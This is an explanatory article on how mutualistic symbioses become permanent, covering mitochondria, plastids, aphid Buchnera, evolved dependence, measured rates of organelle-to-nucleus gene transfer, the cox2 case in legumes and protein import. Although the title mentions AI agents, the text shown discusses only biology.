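# How mutualistic dependence becomes irreversible: organelles, genome-reduced symbionts and the comparison with AI agents

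## Symbionts, organelles and permanent dependence

Symbiosis is the close, long-term association of different kinds of organism. The botanist Anton de Bary defined it in 1879 as "the living together of unlike organisms", and biologists still use the word about as broadly. *Symbiosis in the microbial world* (Raina, Eme and colleagues, 2018) applies it to everything from an exchange of nutrients between free-living microbes to the complete merger of two cells. In many of these associations the partners can separate again, but in others neither can now live without the other, and some of those have lasted more than a hundred million years.

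The most complete merger exists in the cells of almost every animal and plant. Mitochondria, the organelles (specialised parts of a cell) that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. So do plastids, such as green chloroplasts, in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. Archibald (2024), in *Symbiotic revolutions at the interface of genomics and microbiology*, dates the origin of mitochondria, which are older than plastids, to around 2 billion years ago. The estimates that Oborník (2022) collects in *Organellar Evolution* range from about 2.1 billion to just under 1 billion years ago.

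A more recent case comes from aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap. Sap is very poor in essential amino acids, the components of protein that animals cannot make. A bacterium called *Buchnera aphidicola* makes them for the aphid. It lives in special cells in the insect's body and, as *Symbiosis is woman* describes, receives sugars in return. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) reports that *Buchnera* colonised an ancestor of today's aphids 150 million years ago and that almost all of the 5,000 aphid species still carry it.

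In both cases the larger partner is the host and the smaller one, which lives in or on it, is the symbiont. An endosymbiont lives inside the host's cells or body. The relationship is a mutualism if both partners benefit, and parasitism if one benefits at the other's expense. *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite-mutualist continuum*, by Drew, Stevens and King, treats these as the two ends of a scale, along which a partnership moves as its harms and benefits change.

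A partner is obligate if it cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and facultative if it can. Biologists often apply these words to a whole partnership, even though one partner may depend on the other more than the other depends on it. Bobtail squid, for example, use luminous bacteria to avoid predators, but those bacteria can often live in open water without the squid. Aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera* need each other. *Buchnera* passes from mother to offspring, as mitochondria do. This is called vertical transmission, and it ties the symbiont's prospects to the host's, because a bacterium that can reach new hosts only through its host's offspring does badly if the host has none.

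Organelles differ from other endosymbionts mostly in what has happened to their genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one product, usually a protein, and a genome is all of an organism's DNA. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, while human mitochondria have 37. A mitochondrion needs more than a thousand different proteins, and the genes for most of them are in the cell's nucleus, some having moved there from the organelle. The cell makes these proteins and delivers them to the mitochondrion, a process called protein import. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) uses protein import as a working test, under which an organelle relies on proteins from its host for at least some functions other than nutrition. *Buchnera* usually counts as an endosymbiont, but the line is not sharp. Bennett and Moran mention a protein that aphids make and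 that ends up inside *Buchnera* cells, where its function was still unknown. Oborník sees no strict border between endosymbionts and organelles.

Genomes also change by chance, a process called genetic drift. Some individuals leave more offspring than others through luck, and the gene variants they carry become more common. Drift is weak in large populations because chance differences average out, just as ten thousand coin tosses practically never give 70 per cent heads or more, while ten tosses do so about one time in six. In a small population, drift can spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member before natural selection removes it. Bacteria that insects inherit are far more exposed to drift than free-living bacteria, because its strength depends largely on the number of hosts rather than the number of bacteria.

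### How the bacterial origin of organelles came to be accepted

The Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowsky proposed in 1905 that plastids had begun as separate organisms. The French biologist Paul Portier, in 1918, and the American anatomist Ivan Wallin, in the 1920s, made the same case for mitochondria, and both said they had grown mitochondria in culture. They were right about where mitochondria came from, and growing them in culture would have been the most direct proof, but mitochondria have been unable to live outside a cell for a billion years or more. As Archibald points out, what grew on Wallin's plates can only have been contaminating bacteria.

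Lynn Margulis, then publishing as Lynn Sagan, revived the endosymbiont theory in 1967. More than a dozen journals reportedly rejected her manuscript first (Gray, 2017, *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis*). The rival view was that organelles had developed within a single line of descent. In the version the biochemist Ford Doolittle described to Gitschier in *The Philosophical Approach*, bacteria evolved into blue-green algae (now called cyanobacteria), which evolved into more complex algae, which in turn evolved into everything else with a nucleus.

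Comparing genes could show which of the two views was right. If a plastid is a captured cyanobacterium, its genes should resemble those of free-living cyanobacteria more closely than those in the nucleus of its own cell. Linda Bonen, who had helped the microbiologist Carl Woese develop a way to make this comparison, brought the method to Doolittle's laboratory in Halifax. Researchers fed cells radioactive phosphorus, extracted their RNA (a chemical relative of DNA), cut it up with enzymes and compared the fragments. According to Sato's *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*, serious doubts about the theory lasted until the mid-1970s, but evidence from RNA and some chloroplast genes then pointed to cyanobacteria.

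The bacterial origin of mitochondria took longer to establish, because their genomes vary so much between species that some biologists doubted it. Gray gives weight to the jakobids, single-celled organisms whose mitochondrial genome looks like a shrunken bacterial one. That genome groups with those of the alphaproteobacteria, a large group that also has many free-living members. Margulis had also proposed a bacterial origin for the whip-like flagellum of complex cells. Researchers looked for a genome there and found none, and Martin (2017) notes that everyone except Margulis abandoned the idea. The bacterial origin of mitochondria and plastids is now textbook knowledge, but biologists still disagree about what kind of cell took in the first mitochondrion, when it did so, and how a bacterium became part of its host.

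### Benefit and dependence

Aphids have few or no young after an antibiotic kills their *Buchnera*. Missing amino acids cannot be the whole explanation, because Bennett and Moran report that females without *Buchnera* fail to reproduce even when their diet contains enough nutrients. Aphids have come to need the bacterium for their own development, which their ancestors presumably managed without it. Their failure to reproduce without *Buchnera* therefore does not show that the bacterium does them an enormous amount of good.

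Two comparisons are easy to confuse here. The benefit of a symbiont is the difference between how the host does with it and how the host would do if its lineage had never had one. Dependence is a matter of what happens if the symbiont disappears now. de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann (2005), in *Understanding Mutualism When There is Adaptation to the Partner*, call the first difference the ultimate response and the loss on removal the proximate response. The gap between them is what they call evolved dependence: how much worse a host adapted to its partner does alone than a host adapted to living alone. For a host that has adapted to its partner,

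loss on removal = benefit + evolved dependence.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Fitness here is the average number of surviving offspring, scaled so that a host whose lineage never had the symbiont scores 1.0.

| | Early in the partnership | Much later |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness with the symbiont | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Fitness if the lineage had never had it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fitness after losing it | 1.0 | 0 |
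| Benefit | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Evolved dependence | 0 | 1.0 |
| Loss on removal | 0.2 | 1.05 |

The benefit has fallen by three quarters, while the loss on removal has grown more than fivefold. An experimenter who removed the symbiont at the later date would measure only the loss of 1.05, and might well report that the partnership was highly valuable.

The benefit could even turn negative. If fitness with the symbiont falls to 0.9, the host is worse off than if its ancestors had never met the bacterium. But any individual that loses the symbiont leaves no offspring, so natural selection still favours hosts that keep it. Relatives without the symbiont may drive the whole lineage out if they compete for the same food in the same place. Where there are no such relatives, nothing pushes the host back towards independence.

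De Mazancourt and colleagues describe a laboratory case close to this, in which Kwang Jeon studied amoebae that bacteria had infected. At first the infection killed many of the amoebae and slowed the growth of the rest. Five years later the harm had gone and neither the amoebae nor the bacteria could survive without the other, although the amoebae were roughly no better off than before the infection. The parasitic wasp *Asobara tabida* may be a natural example. Its females cannot produce mature eggs without *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that is more often a parasite in insects. One proposal is that the bacterium already made a substance needed for egg production, and the wasp then lost the ability to make its own. Sullivan (2017) uses "addictive" for partnerships like these, in which the host needs the symbiont but gets no obvious service from it.

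This kind of dependence need not be fatal, either. Some populations of field gentian (*Gentianella campestris*), all with a history of grazing or mowing, set more seed after grazing animals damage them. These plants probably hold back dormant buds until the danger has passed, and so do poorly if no animal ever comes. Researchers who compared grazed and ungrazed populations found neither long-term benefit nor long-term harm from grazing.

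That comparison was possible because Jeon had the amoebae's uninfected ancestors as a baseline. No such baseline exists for mitochondria or *Buchnera*. No aphids survive from before the partnership, and modern aphids do not live long enough without the bacterium to adapt to its absence. Some biologists nevertheless want to reserve the word mutualism for a benefit in the long-term sense. De Mazancourt and colleagues reply that hardly anyone has measured such a benefit, and that the removal experiment is the only workable test. They are probably right about the practice, but a removal experiment, however dramatic its result, reveals little about whether the host has benefited from the partnership. *Buchnera* very likely brought a large benefit at the start, since it let insects live on a food that could not otherwise sustain them, but how much of that benefit remains is much harder to determine.

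Even less is known about how symbiosis affects the symbiont. Drew and colleagues observe that researchers rarely test whether a supposed mutualist gains anything, and that some hosts may be exploiting their symbionts. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, list entrapment, loss of autonomy and digestion among the possible consequences for a symbiont. *Buchnera* cannot leave its aphid hosts, but this is poor evidence that it has benefited from living in them.

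### Three meanings of "irreversible"

In October 2014 the US National Academy of Sciences held a colloquium in Irvine, California, called "Symbioses Becoming Permanent: The Origins and Evolutionary Trajectories of Organelles". The title implies that a symbiosis can become permanent by degrees, with organelles as the clearest outcome, and the papers discussed insect bacteria alongside mitochondria on that basis. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, asked how organisms that once reproduced separately come to form a single, more complex one. Bennett and Moran, writing about aphids, compared inherited symbiosis to a rabbit hole, in which the symbiont decays, the host adapts to compensate, and the journey is "generally irreversible".

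That word can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Permanent dependence can mean that at least one partner would now die or leave no offspring if the two were separated. Experiments can determine whether this is true, and have done so for aphids.

Irreversibility can also mean that the lineage can never evolve back to independence. This is a much stronger claim, because a host that would die if it lost its symbiont tomorrow might still, over a million years, find another source for whatever the symbiont supplies. Some parasites have done so with their plastids. The malaria parasite descends from photosynthetic ancestors and still has a plastid, which no longer photosynthesizes but makes other compounds that the cell needs. Its relative *Cryptosporidium* has no plastid, and Oborník attributes such losses to the parasites' ability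 to take the necessary compounds from the animals they infect. No experiment runs long enough to show that a return to independence is impossible, so the evidence has to come from searching family trees for lineages that made one. Finding none may only mean that such returns are rare. *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* reports support for the prediction that less dependent partners return to autonomy more often, which suggests that this kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree.

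Finally, it can mean that no other partner could replace the current one. A host may need a symbiont without needing the particular one it has, in which case it can switch partners and be just as dependent on the new one. Insects have often replaced old bacterial partners with new ones, and *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects* ranks such replacements among the important driving forces of insect evolution. Some algae have also exchanged one plastid for another.

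Each of these questions has to be asked separately about the host and the symbiont, because the answers can differ. A host that replaces its symbiont survives, but the old symbiont dies out if it has nowhere else to live. According to *Extended genomes*, the build-up of harmful mutations can leave an inherited symbiont unable to move to another host species. *Buchnera* has continued to lose genes and has no known life outside insects, so it seems very unlikely to become independent. The aphid cannot live without *Buchnera* now, but it is less certain whether it could ever evolve to do so or accept a replacement. The case that it could not rests on the fact that almost every aphid species has kept the same bacterium for 150 million years.

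## How genes moved from organelles to the nucleus

Some of the nuclear genes that mitochondria and plastids now depend on came from the organelles. Biologists call this movement endosymbiotic gene transfer and can still observe its first stages, because DNA continues to escape from the organelles into nuclear chromosomes. Nearly all of this DNA has no function when it arrives. A gene's transfer is complete only when a nuclear copy performs its function and the organelle has lost the original.

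### The steps of a working transfer

A transfer starts with a spare copy of the organelle's genome. A cell usually has many mitochondria or plastids, each with its own copies, so one can break without the cell losing any genes.

1. An organelle breaks open and its DNA spills into the cell. Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung (2026), in *Plastid genes in motion*, name two occasions when this happens in plants: heat, which can rupture plastids, and the ripening of pollen, when plastids and their DNA break down.
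2. Some of the DNA reaches the nucleus. Unless it joins a chromosome, it normally disappears as the cell divides.
3. A chromosome breaks right through. The enzymes that rejoin the ends sometimes join the stray DNA in between them, and from then on the cell copies it along with the rest of the chromosome.
4. The inserted gene starts to work. For this it needs a promoter, a stretch of DNA where the cell begins to read a gene, and it has to be of the type that the nucleus uses. If the protein is to go back to the organelle, the gene usually also needs a targeting signal, an extra piece of protein that the organelle's import machinery recognises.
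5. The protein reaches the organelle, which now has two sources of it.
6. One of the two copies fails. If the nuclear copy fails, the cell is back where it started. If the organelle's copy fails and the lineage loses all working versions of it, the nuclear copy becomes essential.

A lineage can reverse the transfer at any point before it loses the organelle's copy. Inserted DNA can drop out of the chromosome, and a working nuclear copy can stop functioning without harm while the organelle's own copy still works. Zhong and colleagues consider the transfer irreversible once the nuclear copy becomes essential. A mutation might in principle restore a dead organelle gene, but this becomes less likely as further damage builds up. The plastid gene *rps16* in thale cress (*Arabidopsis*) is at this stage. A nuclear gene has taken over its function, and although the plastid still copies *rps16* into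 RNA, the gene no longer does anything useful.

### Measuring the escape of DNA

In 1990, Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox measured how often yeast cells complete the first step of gene transfer, the movement of DNA from the mitochondria to the nucleus. Their yeast had a broken nuclear gene for making uracil, which yeast needs to grow. They put an intact copy of the gene on a plasmid, a small separate piece of DNA, inside the mitochondria. The gene had no effect there, so a cell could grow without added uracil only if the plasmid had reached its nucleus. The plasmid moved to the nucleus about 2 times per 100,000 cells per generation. Movement from the nucleus to the mitochondria was at least 100,000 times rarer, and *Intracellular gene transfer in action* (Adams, Song and colleagues, 1999) describes it as undetectable.

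Most of this DNA never joined a chromosome. In 1993 Thorsness and Fox put a different test gene into the mitochondrial genome itself, together with a sequence that allows DNA to replicate in the nucleus outside the chromosomes. They found about 5 escapes per million cells per generation. Sheppard (2009), in *Endosymbiotic Evolution*, points out that the DNA joined a chromosome in fewer than 1 per cent of these escapes, which puts the rate of lasting transfer below about 5 per 100 million cells per generation.

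Tobacco is better suited to finding lasting insertions, because a single plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds. In 2003 Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis gave tobacco plastids a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, designed to work only in the nucleus. They fertilised ordinary plants with pollen from the altered ones. Tobacco seedlings normally get their plastids from the mother, so resistance in a seedling meant the gene had entered the pollen's nuclear DNA. Sixteen of about 250,000 seedlings had a heritable insertion, roughly 1 in 16,000. Many of the inserted pieces were more than 20,000 DNA letters long. The true rate of insertion must be higher, since the test detected only pieces of plastid DNA that included the resistance gene.

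Sheppard ran the cross in both directions. When the altered plants supplied the pollen, 13 of 146,000 seedlings were resistant, or about 1 in 11,000. When they were the mothers, only 1 of 273,000 seedlings was resistant; at the rate seen with pollen, there would have been about 24. The breakdown of plastids in developing pollen probably explains the difference. About half of the resistant plants passed the gene to fewer offspring than expected because it had been lost from the chromosome.

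Stegemann and colleagues, also in 2003, looked for transfer in tobacco leaf cells. They grew 12 resistant plants from 20 leaves and estimated a rate of about 1 transfer per 5 million cells. Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair*, that such a rate depends on how long the experiment lasts. They kept 20,813 pieces of leaf, about 1.04 billion cells, on kanamycin for around 120 days, and resistant shoots appeared at a steady pace throughout. A rate per cell per day is therefore more useful. The highest they measured was 1 transfer per 35 million cells per day.

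That rate came from plants in which Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues had disabled one or the other of the two main ways that plant cells repair broken chromosomes. Insertions became more frequent, even though repair enzymes are what insert the stray DNA. In pollen, which the team tested on 647,200 seedlings, they became 5 to 20 times as frequent. The likely reason is that breaks stay open longer, giving the remaining repair route more chances to insert organelle DNA. The number of shoots with at least temporary resistance hardly changed, which suggests that about as much DNA was reaching the nucleus as before, so insertion seems to be the step that limits raw transfer. Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues also think that suppressing organelle DNA matters in evolution because that DNA is dangerous. That is possible, but cells need to repair their chromosomes anyway, so the experiment cannot show that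 repair evolved for this purpose.

In humans, researchers can search for insertions of mitochondrial DNA that a child has and neither parent does. In *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes*, Wei, Schon and colleagues (2022) examined 8,201 sets of mother, father and child and found three new insertions in two families, or about 1 affected birth in 4,000. Because this rate is based on only two families, its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 1,100. More than 99 per cent of the people in the study had at least one older insertion that is missing from the standard reference genome.

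Later surveys have found many more. *Mitochondrial Genome Variants and Nuclear Mitochondrial DNA Segments in 7331 Individuals* (2025) counted 1,466 distinct insertions. Such totals depend on how much evidence researchers require for each insertion. Wei and colleagues counted 1,637 under a strict rule and 3,829 under a looser one. A 2026 survey of 2,519 people, *Introgressed mitochondrial fragments from archaic hominins alter nuclear genome function*, traced some insertions to interbreeding with archaic humans. Mitochondrial DNA also enters the chromosomes of ordinary body cells. Zhou, Karan and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear mitochondrial DNA insertions are prevalent in the human brain*, found more insertions in 798 samples of brain tissue than in 389 samples of immune cells from blood. The samples came from different people, so they do not directly show that insertions build up with age.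 Children do not inherit insertions in brain cells.

### From raw transfer to a working gene

About 1 in 4,000 babies is born with a new piece of mitochondrial DNA in their chromosomes. With about 130 million births a year, that is roughly 32,000 babies a year, with a confidence interval of about 4,000 to 115,000.

Few of these pieces will last. A new insertion starts on one chromosome, and each person has two copies of nearly every chromosome. In a population of *N* people it is therefore one copy among 2*N*, and if it has no effect on survival, its chance of eventually spreading to everyone by genetic drift is 1/(2*N*). If a fraction *u* of births brings a new insertion, the number per generation that will eventually spread to everyone is

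*N* × *u* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*/2.

Population size cancels out of the calculation, so *u* = 0.000244 and 25 years to a generation give about five lasting insertions per million years. The real number is probably lower, because Wei and colleagues found that larger insertions tend to be rarer, a sign that natural selection removes some of them. Insertions have still accumulated, and *Comprehensive Identification of Mitochondrial Pseudogenes (NUMTs) in the Human Telomere-to-Telomere Reference Genome* cites counts of 612 to 1,049 fixed insertions in an earlier version of the human reference genome.

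None of these insertions has replaced a mitochondrial gene. Human mitochondria still have the 13 protein genes that Adams and colleagues describe as standard in animals. One obstacle is size, since half of the insertions that Wei and colleagues found were no longer than about 156 letters and most genes for mitochondrial proteins are much longer. Another is that animal mitochondria use a slightly different genetic code from the nucleus. A sequence that codes for the amino acid tryptophan in a human mitochondrion is a stop signal in a nuclear gene, so an exact copy of most mitochondrial genes would produce a truncated protein.

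Plant organelles use the same genetic code as the nucleus, and the pieces of plastid DNA that enter tobacco chromosomes are often long enough to include several genes. But these genes arrive without a suitable promoter or targeting signal. Cells may also silence the inserted DNA with chemical tags, and mutations gradually ruin any gene that does nothing useful.

Stegemann and Bock recreated the activation step in 2006. They started with tobacco plants in which a piece of plastid DNA had already moved to the nucleus, carrying a second antibiotic-resistance gene that was silent there. They then selected for cells in which this gene had switched on. In the resulting plants, DNA rearrangements had put the gene next to the promoter of a neighbouring nuclear gene. The resistance gene did not need a new signal to mark its end, because the plastid DNA that had moved with it could serve that purpose.

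This was a shortcut because the selected protein did not have to return to the plastid. In nature, a transferred gene can gain a promoter and a targeting signal at once if it lands in the right place. Sheppard describes how the mitochondrial gene *rps14* in rice landed inside a nuclear gene whose protein already went to the mitochondrion. The cell now makes both proteins from that stretch of DNA, with the same targeting signal.

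Even when the nuclear copy has all the parts it needs, it may produce too little protein. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer of chloroplast rbcL and atpB genes to nucleus enables partial rescue*, moved two plastid genes to the nucleus in the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*. They rewrote each gene to suit the nucleus, added a promoter and a targeting signal, and put it into algae that lacked the plastid original. The proteins reached the plastid and joined the right molecular complexes, but at only 7 to 10 per cent of the normal amount for *atpB* and under 6 per cent for *rbcL*, which codes for part of the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. The *atpB* algae could grow fairly well by photosynthesis, but the *rbcL* algae needed air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide to do so, more than a hundred times the usual level. In nature, an alga with such a weak nuclear copy of *rbcL* would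 still need the copy in its plastid.

Some plant genes have nevertheless moved many times. Sheppard cites a survey of 309 species of flowering plant that found 24 separate losses of the gene *infA* from the plastid. A similar survey of 277 species found 26 losses of *rps10* from the mitochondrion. Most of these losses probably followed a working transfer, although researchers have found the nuclear copy in only some of the lineages. The losses occurred across well over a hundred million years of plant evolution, whereas a tobacco plant can produce several new raw insertions in one season's seeds.

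### A transfer caught midway: *cox2* in legumes

The stage when a gene works in both the mitochondrion and the nucleus should be short, because either copy can be lost without harm while the other works. A few species in the legume family, which includes beans and peas, still have two working copies of *cox2*, a gene that codes for part of an enzyme mitochondria use in respiration. Adams and colleagues tested 392 genera of legumes for the mitochondrial copy, then examined both copies in more than 25 genera. They found a nuclear copy in only one branch of the family, where the gene had probably moved to the nucleus just once.

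Plant mitochondria edit their RNA, changing certain letters before they use it. The nuclear *cox2* already has the changed letters, so it must have come from edited RNA that a cell copied back into DNA. The transfers in the tobacco experiments seem to have involved large pieces of DNA instead. The nuclear *cox2* probably took its targeting signal from another gene. Daley, Adams and colleagues (2002), in *Gene transfer from mitochondrion to nucleus*, found that this signal lies between two introns, stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA. This would make it easier for the signal to move between genes as a unit.

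Since then, different legumes have gone different ways.

| Legume | Mitochondrial *cox2* | Nuclear *cox2* |
|---|---|---|
| *Dumasia* | Active | Active |
| Bush clover (*Lespedeza*) | Weakly active | Active |
| Hog peanut (*Amphicarpa*) | Active | Weakly active |
| Soybean | Intact, but its RNA is almost unedited and useless | Active |
| Cowpea | Gone | Active |
| Yam bean (*Pachyrhizus*) | Active | Intact but silent |
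| *Cologania* | Active | Damaged and silent |

Only five of the legumes still have intact copies in both the nucleus and the mitochondrion that produce usable RNA. Soybean and cowpea have completed the transfer to the nucleus. In yam bean and *Cologania*, the nuclear copy worked in an ancestor but later failed, so these plants again rely on the mitochondrial gene. Across the family tree, the nuclear and mitochondrial copies have each stopped working three to five times. Adams and colleagues conclude that neither location was better for the plant and that chance mutations determined which copy survived.

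Most of the tests used young leaves. A copy that seems weak or silent there could be important in seeds or roots, which would favor keeping both copies. But later tests on several other soybean tissues also found little mitochondrial *cox2* RNA. Differences between tissues also cannot explain the permanent damage in other species, such as four extra nucleotides in the nuclear gene of *Cologania*.

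### Why the traffic runs one way

If chance decides which copy of a gene is lost, it seems odd that genes have accumulated in the nucleus. Adams and colleagues called this a paradox and suggested that the answer might be a "gene transfer ratchet", which Ford Doolittle had proposed in 1998. Doolittle was writing about how DNA from the bacteria that early complex cells ate could occasionally end up in the nucleus and replace the cell's own genes, but the same reasoning works for organelles.

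Gene transfer can act as a ratchet, so that genes collect in the nucleus without any advantage in being there, provided that working transfers keep happening and returns do not. Suppose that after each working transfer, the organelle's copy and the nuclear copy are equally likely to be lost. If the nuclear copy is lost, the organelle still has the gene, and another transfer can happen later. If the organelle's copy is lost, the gene is in the nucleus for good, because almost nothing comes back. After ten working transfers, the chance that the organelle still has the gene is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Even if the organelle's copy survived nine times out of ten, it would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty transfers.

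In 2004, Timmis and co-authors gave a physical reason for the lack of gene transfer from the nucleus back to organelles. A cell with many mitochondria or plastids can survive when one bursts and releases its DNA. But it has only one nucleus, and if that bursts, the cell dies and leaves no descendants to inherit the transferred gene. A nuclear gene that got into an organelle would also be in just one of many organelle genomes, and would need an organelle-type promoter to work.

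If this argument is right, cells with a single plastid should have little plastid DNA in the nucleus. Sheppard reports that *Chlamydomonas* and the malaria parasite, which each have one plastid, do have relatively few such insertions, compared with about 300 in thale cress and over 2,000 in rice. Larger genomes have more breaks, which may partly explain why rice has more insertions than thale cress. But genome size is a poor explanation for the low number in *Chlamydomonas*, whose nuclear genome is nearly as large as that of thale cress.

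DNA moves mostly, but not only, from organelles to the nucleus. According to *Horizontal Gene Transfer Involving Chloroplasts*, the mitochondria of most seed plants examined so far contain sequences from both the nucleus and the plastids, apparently because plant mitochondria readily take up foreign DNA. Plastids rarely do. The ratchet argument depends on working genes, whose movement is much closer to one-way.

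Natural selection may still have favoured some moves. A gene in the nucleus can recombine during sexual reproduction, which helps selection remove harmful mutations, and it is away from the damaging by-products of respiration and photosynthesis. Both arguments are weak for plants, whose organelle genes mutate more slowly than their nuclear ones; the nuclear *cox2* has changed about ten times as fast as the mitochondrial copy. A cell may also need fewer resources to maintain one nuclear gene than copies in hundreds of organelles. *Cox2* is only one gene in one branch of the legumes, and Adams and colleagues accept that selection may have mattered for other genes, or earlier in the history of organelles. The ratchet alone also cannot explain why organelles have kept any genes, which depends partly on which proteins a cell can import.

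### How much of the plant nucleus came from the plastid

In the best-known estimate, from 2002, Martin and colleagues traced about 18 per cent of the nuclear genes of thale cress to the plastid's ancestor. *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, by Sheppard and Timmis, puts this at about 4,500 genes. Zhong and colleagues still use the figure in 2026, but other estimates are lower. In 2008 Deusch and colleagues estimated about 14 per cent for thale cress, rice, *Chlamydomonas* and a red alga. *Did an ancient chlamydial endosymbiosis facilitate the establishment of primary plastids?* cites only 9.1 per cent for *Cyanophora*, an alga from another early branch of the plastid-bearing lineages.

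Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Researchers count a gene as plastid-derived if its closest relatives are in cyanobacteria, the group from which plastids descend. The 2002 study compared plant genes with those of 3 cyanobacteria and 16 other bacteria and archaea (the other group of cells without a nucleus), while the 2008 study used 9 cyanobacteria and 215 others. With so few genomes in the first comparison, a gene could look cyanobacterial because a closer relative was missing. Bacteria also exchange genes with one another, so a gene that cyanobacteria have today may not have been in the one that became the plastid. The 14 per cent figure is therefore the better estimate for thale cress, though not a precise count. The low figure for *Cyanophora* may partly reflect a real difference between lineages.

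Only about half of the genes in the 2002 estimate seem to make proteins for the plastid, and the others have different functions in the cell. Fragments of organelle genes can also gain new functions. In poplar trees, part of a plastid gene is now part of a nuclear gene called *BOOSTER*, which makes photosynthesis more efficient when the gene is especially active. Once a plastid depends on a gene that has moved to the nucleus, it cannot live without the host. But the host can use many of the genes it took from the plastid for other functions, and would not necessarily lose them if it lost its plastids.

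## Protein import and the genes organelles keep

After a gene moves from an organelle to the nucleus, the organelle can use the gene's protein only if that protein can enter it. Proteins are too large to cross a membrane unaided, and mitochondria and plant plastids each have two membranes. How proteins cross these membranes helps explain the host's control over its organelles and the small set of genes that organelles still have.

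### How a protein gets in

Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, make a typical mitochondrial protein in the main body of the cell, with a targeting signal at its front end. Proteins called chaperones keep it unfolded so that it can fit through a narrow channel. Receptors on the mitochondrion's outer membrane recognise the signal and pass the protein to a channel called Tom40. A second channel, part of a group of proteins called TIM23, takes it through the inner membrane. An enzyme inside the mitochondrion then cuts off the signal, and the protein folds into its working shape.

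Plastids use a separate set of proteins for import. Their outer and inner channels, TOC and TIC, join so that a protein can cross both membranes in one step, and an enzyme inside the plastid removes the signal. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) also describes alternative routes. For example, some water-repelling proteins of the mitochondrion's inner membrane have their signal within the protein instead of at the front, and enter the membrane through another group of proteins, TIM22.

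The bacterial ancestors of organelles had no way to import proteins. Bacteria can export proteins or insert them into their membranes, but the machinery for this does not work in reverse. Toc75, part of the plastid's outer channel, is related to a protein that bacteria use to build their outer membrane. Its partner in the channel, Toc159, seems to have arisen in complex cells, and researchers have not found a bacterial ancestor for Tom40, the mitochondrial channel protein. Sørensen and colleagues think the complexity of these import systems is probably a main obstacle to the evolution of new organelles.

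### Control of growth and division

A human mitochondrion makes only 13 of the thousand or more proteins it uses. Of its 37 genes, 13 code for these proteins and 24 code for the RNA molecules it needs to make them.

Mitochondria import the enzyme that copies their DNA. Nuclear genes also code for proteins that pinch mitochondria and plastids in two when they divide. A mitochondrion therefore cannot copy its genome or reproduce without the host, and changes in nuclear genes can alter how fast it does either.

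Bennett and Moran think this is the main reason why mitochondria and plastids have avoided the decay of bacteria that insects inherit. Mitochondria have kept working for a billion years or more, while many insect lineages have had to add a new bacterium or replace the old one. Yet animal mitochondria, like these bacteria, pass from mother to offspring with little or no recombination, which exposes them to Muller's ratchet, the stepwise build-up of harmful mutations.

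On this argument, the difference lies in which genes each partner still has. The insect bacteria with the smallest genomes have kept mostly genes for copying DNA, reading genes and building proteins. A mutation in one of these genes can make a bacterium multiply faster than its neighbours in the same insect. Its descendants then reach more of the insect's offspring, even if the insect has fewer offspring as a result. Mitochondria have much less scope for this because most of the genes that control their replication are in the nucleus. The genes they have kept mainly affect how well the host's cells get energy, so natural selection among hosts tends to remove damaged versions. Mitochondria also have less DNA to damage. The human mitochondrial genome has about 16,600 DNA letters, compared with about 640,000 for *Buchnera* in the pea aphid.

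This is plausible, but the evidence compares two kinds of partnership that also differ in other ways. Bennett and Moran point out that in female animals, strong selection among the cells that give rise to eggs removes many harmful mitochondrial mutations before they reach the next generation. That would slow mitochondrial decay wherever the replication genes were. It is unknown how far sap-feeding insects select among their bacteria in a similar way, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in decay is due to the replication genes having moved.

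Insect symbionts have also had little chance to move genes into their hosts' nuclei, as organelles did. Mitochondria and plastids began in single-celled hosts, where DNA that reached the nucleus could pass to the next generation whenever the cell divided. Most insect symbionts live in special cells. *Endosymbioses Have Shaped the Evolution of Biological Diversity and Complexity* (Bennett, Kwak and Maynard, 2024) reports that these symbionts rarely directly contact the nuclei of the cells that form eggs and sperm. DNA that escapes from the symbionts is therefore usually lost when the insect dies. The pea aphid has no working gene from *Buchnera*, although it has acquired 12 from other bacteria.

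Some host proteins do get into the bacteria that live in insects. *Nardonella*, a symbiont of weevils, has only about 200 genes, and almost the only thing it still makes for its host is tyrosine, an amino acid that weevils need for their hard outer covering. *Nardonella* lacks the enzyme for the last step of making tyrosine. In the red palm weevil, researchers found two weevil enzymes that can perform this step inside *Nardonella* cells, and tyrosine production depends on them. If further experiments confirm the import, the weevil controls the final step in making its symbiont's main product.

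### Why any genes stay

Keeping a genome in an organelle takes a lot of resources, since even a single protein gene there needs RNA molecules to translate it. Mitochondria still nearly always keep some genes. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024) gives a range from about 67 protein genes in the jakobid *Andalucia godoyi* to two in *Chromera velia*, a single-celled organism that lives in corals. Plastids have up to about 240.

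One explanation for why organelles keep some genes is that the proteins they encode are too hydrophobic (water-repelling) to import. Proteins that sit inside a membrane have long hydrophobic stretches, which could stick in the import channels. The cell could also wrongly send these proteins to the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes where it makes many of its own membrane proteins.

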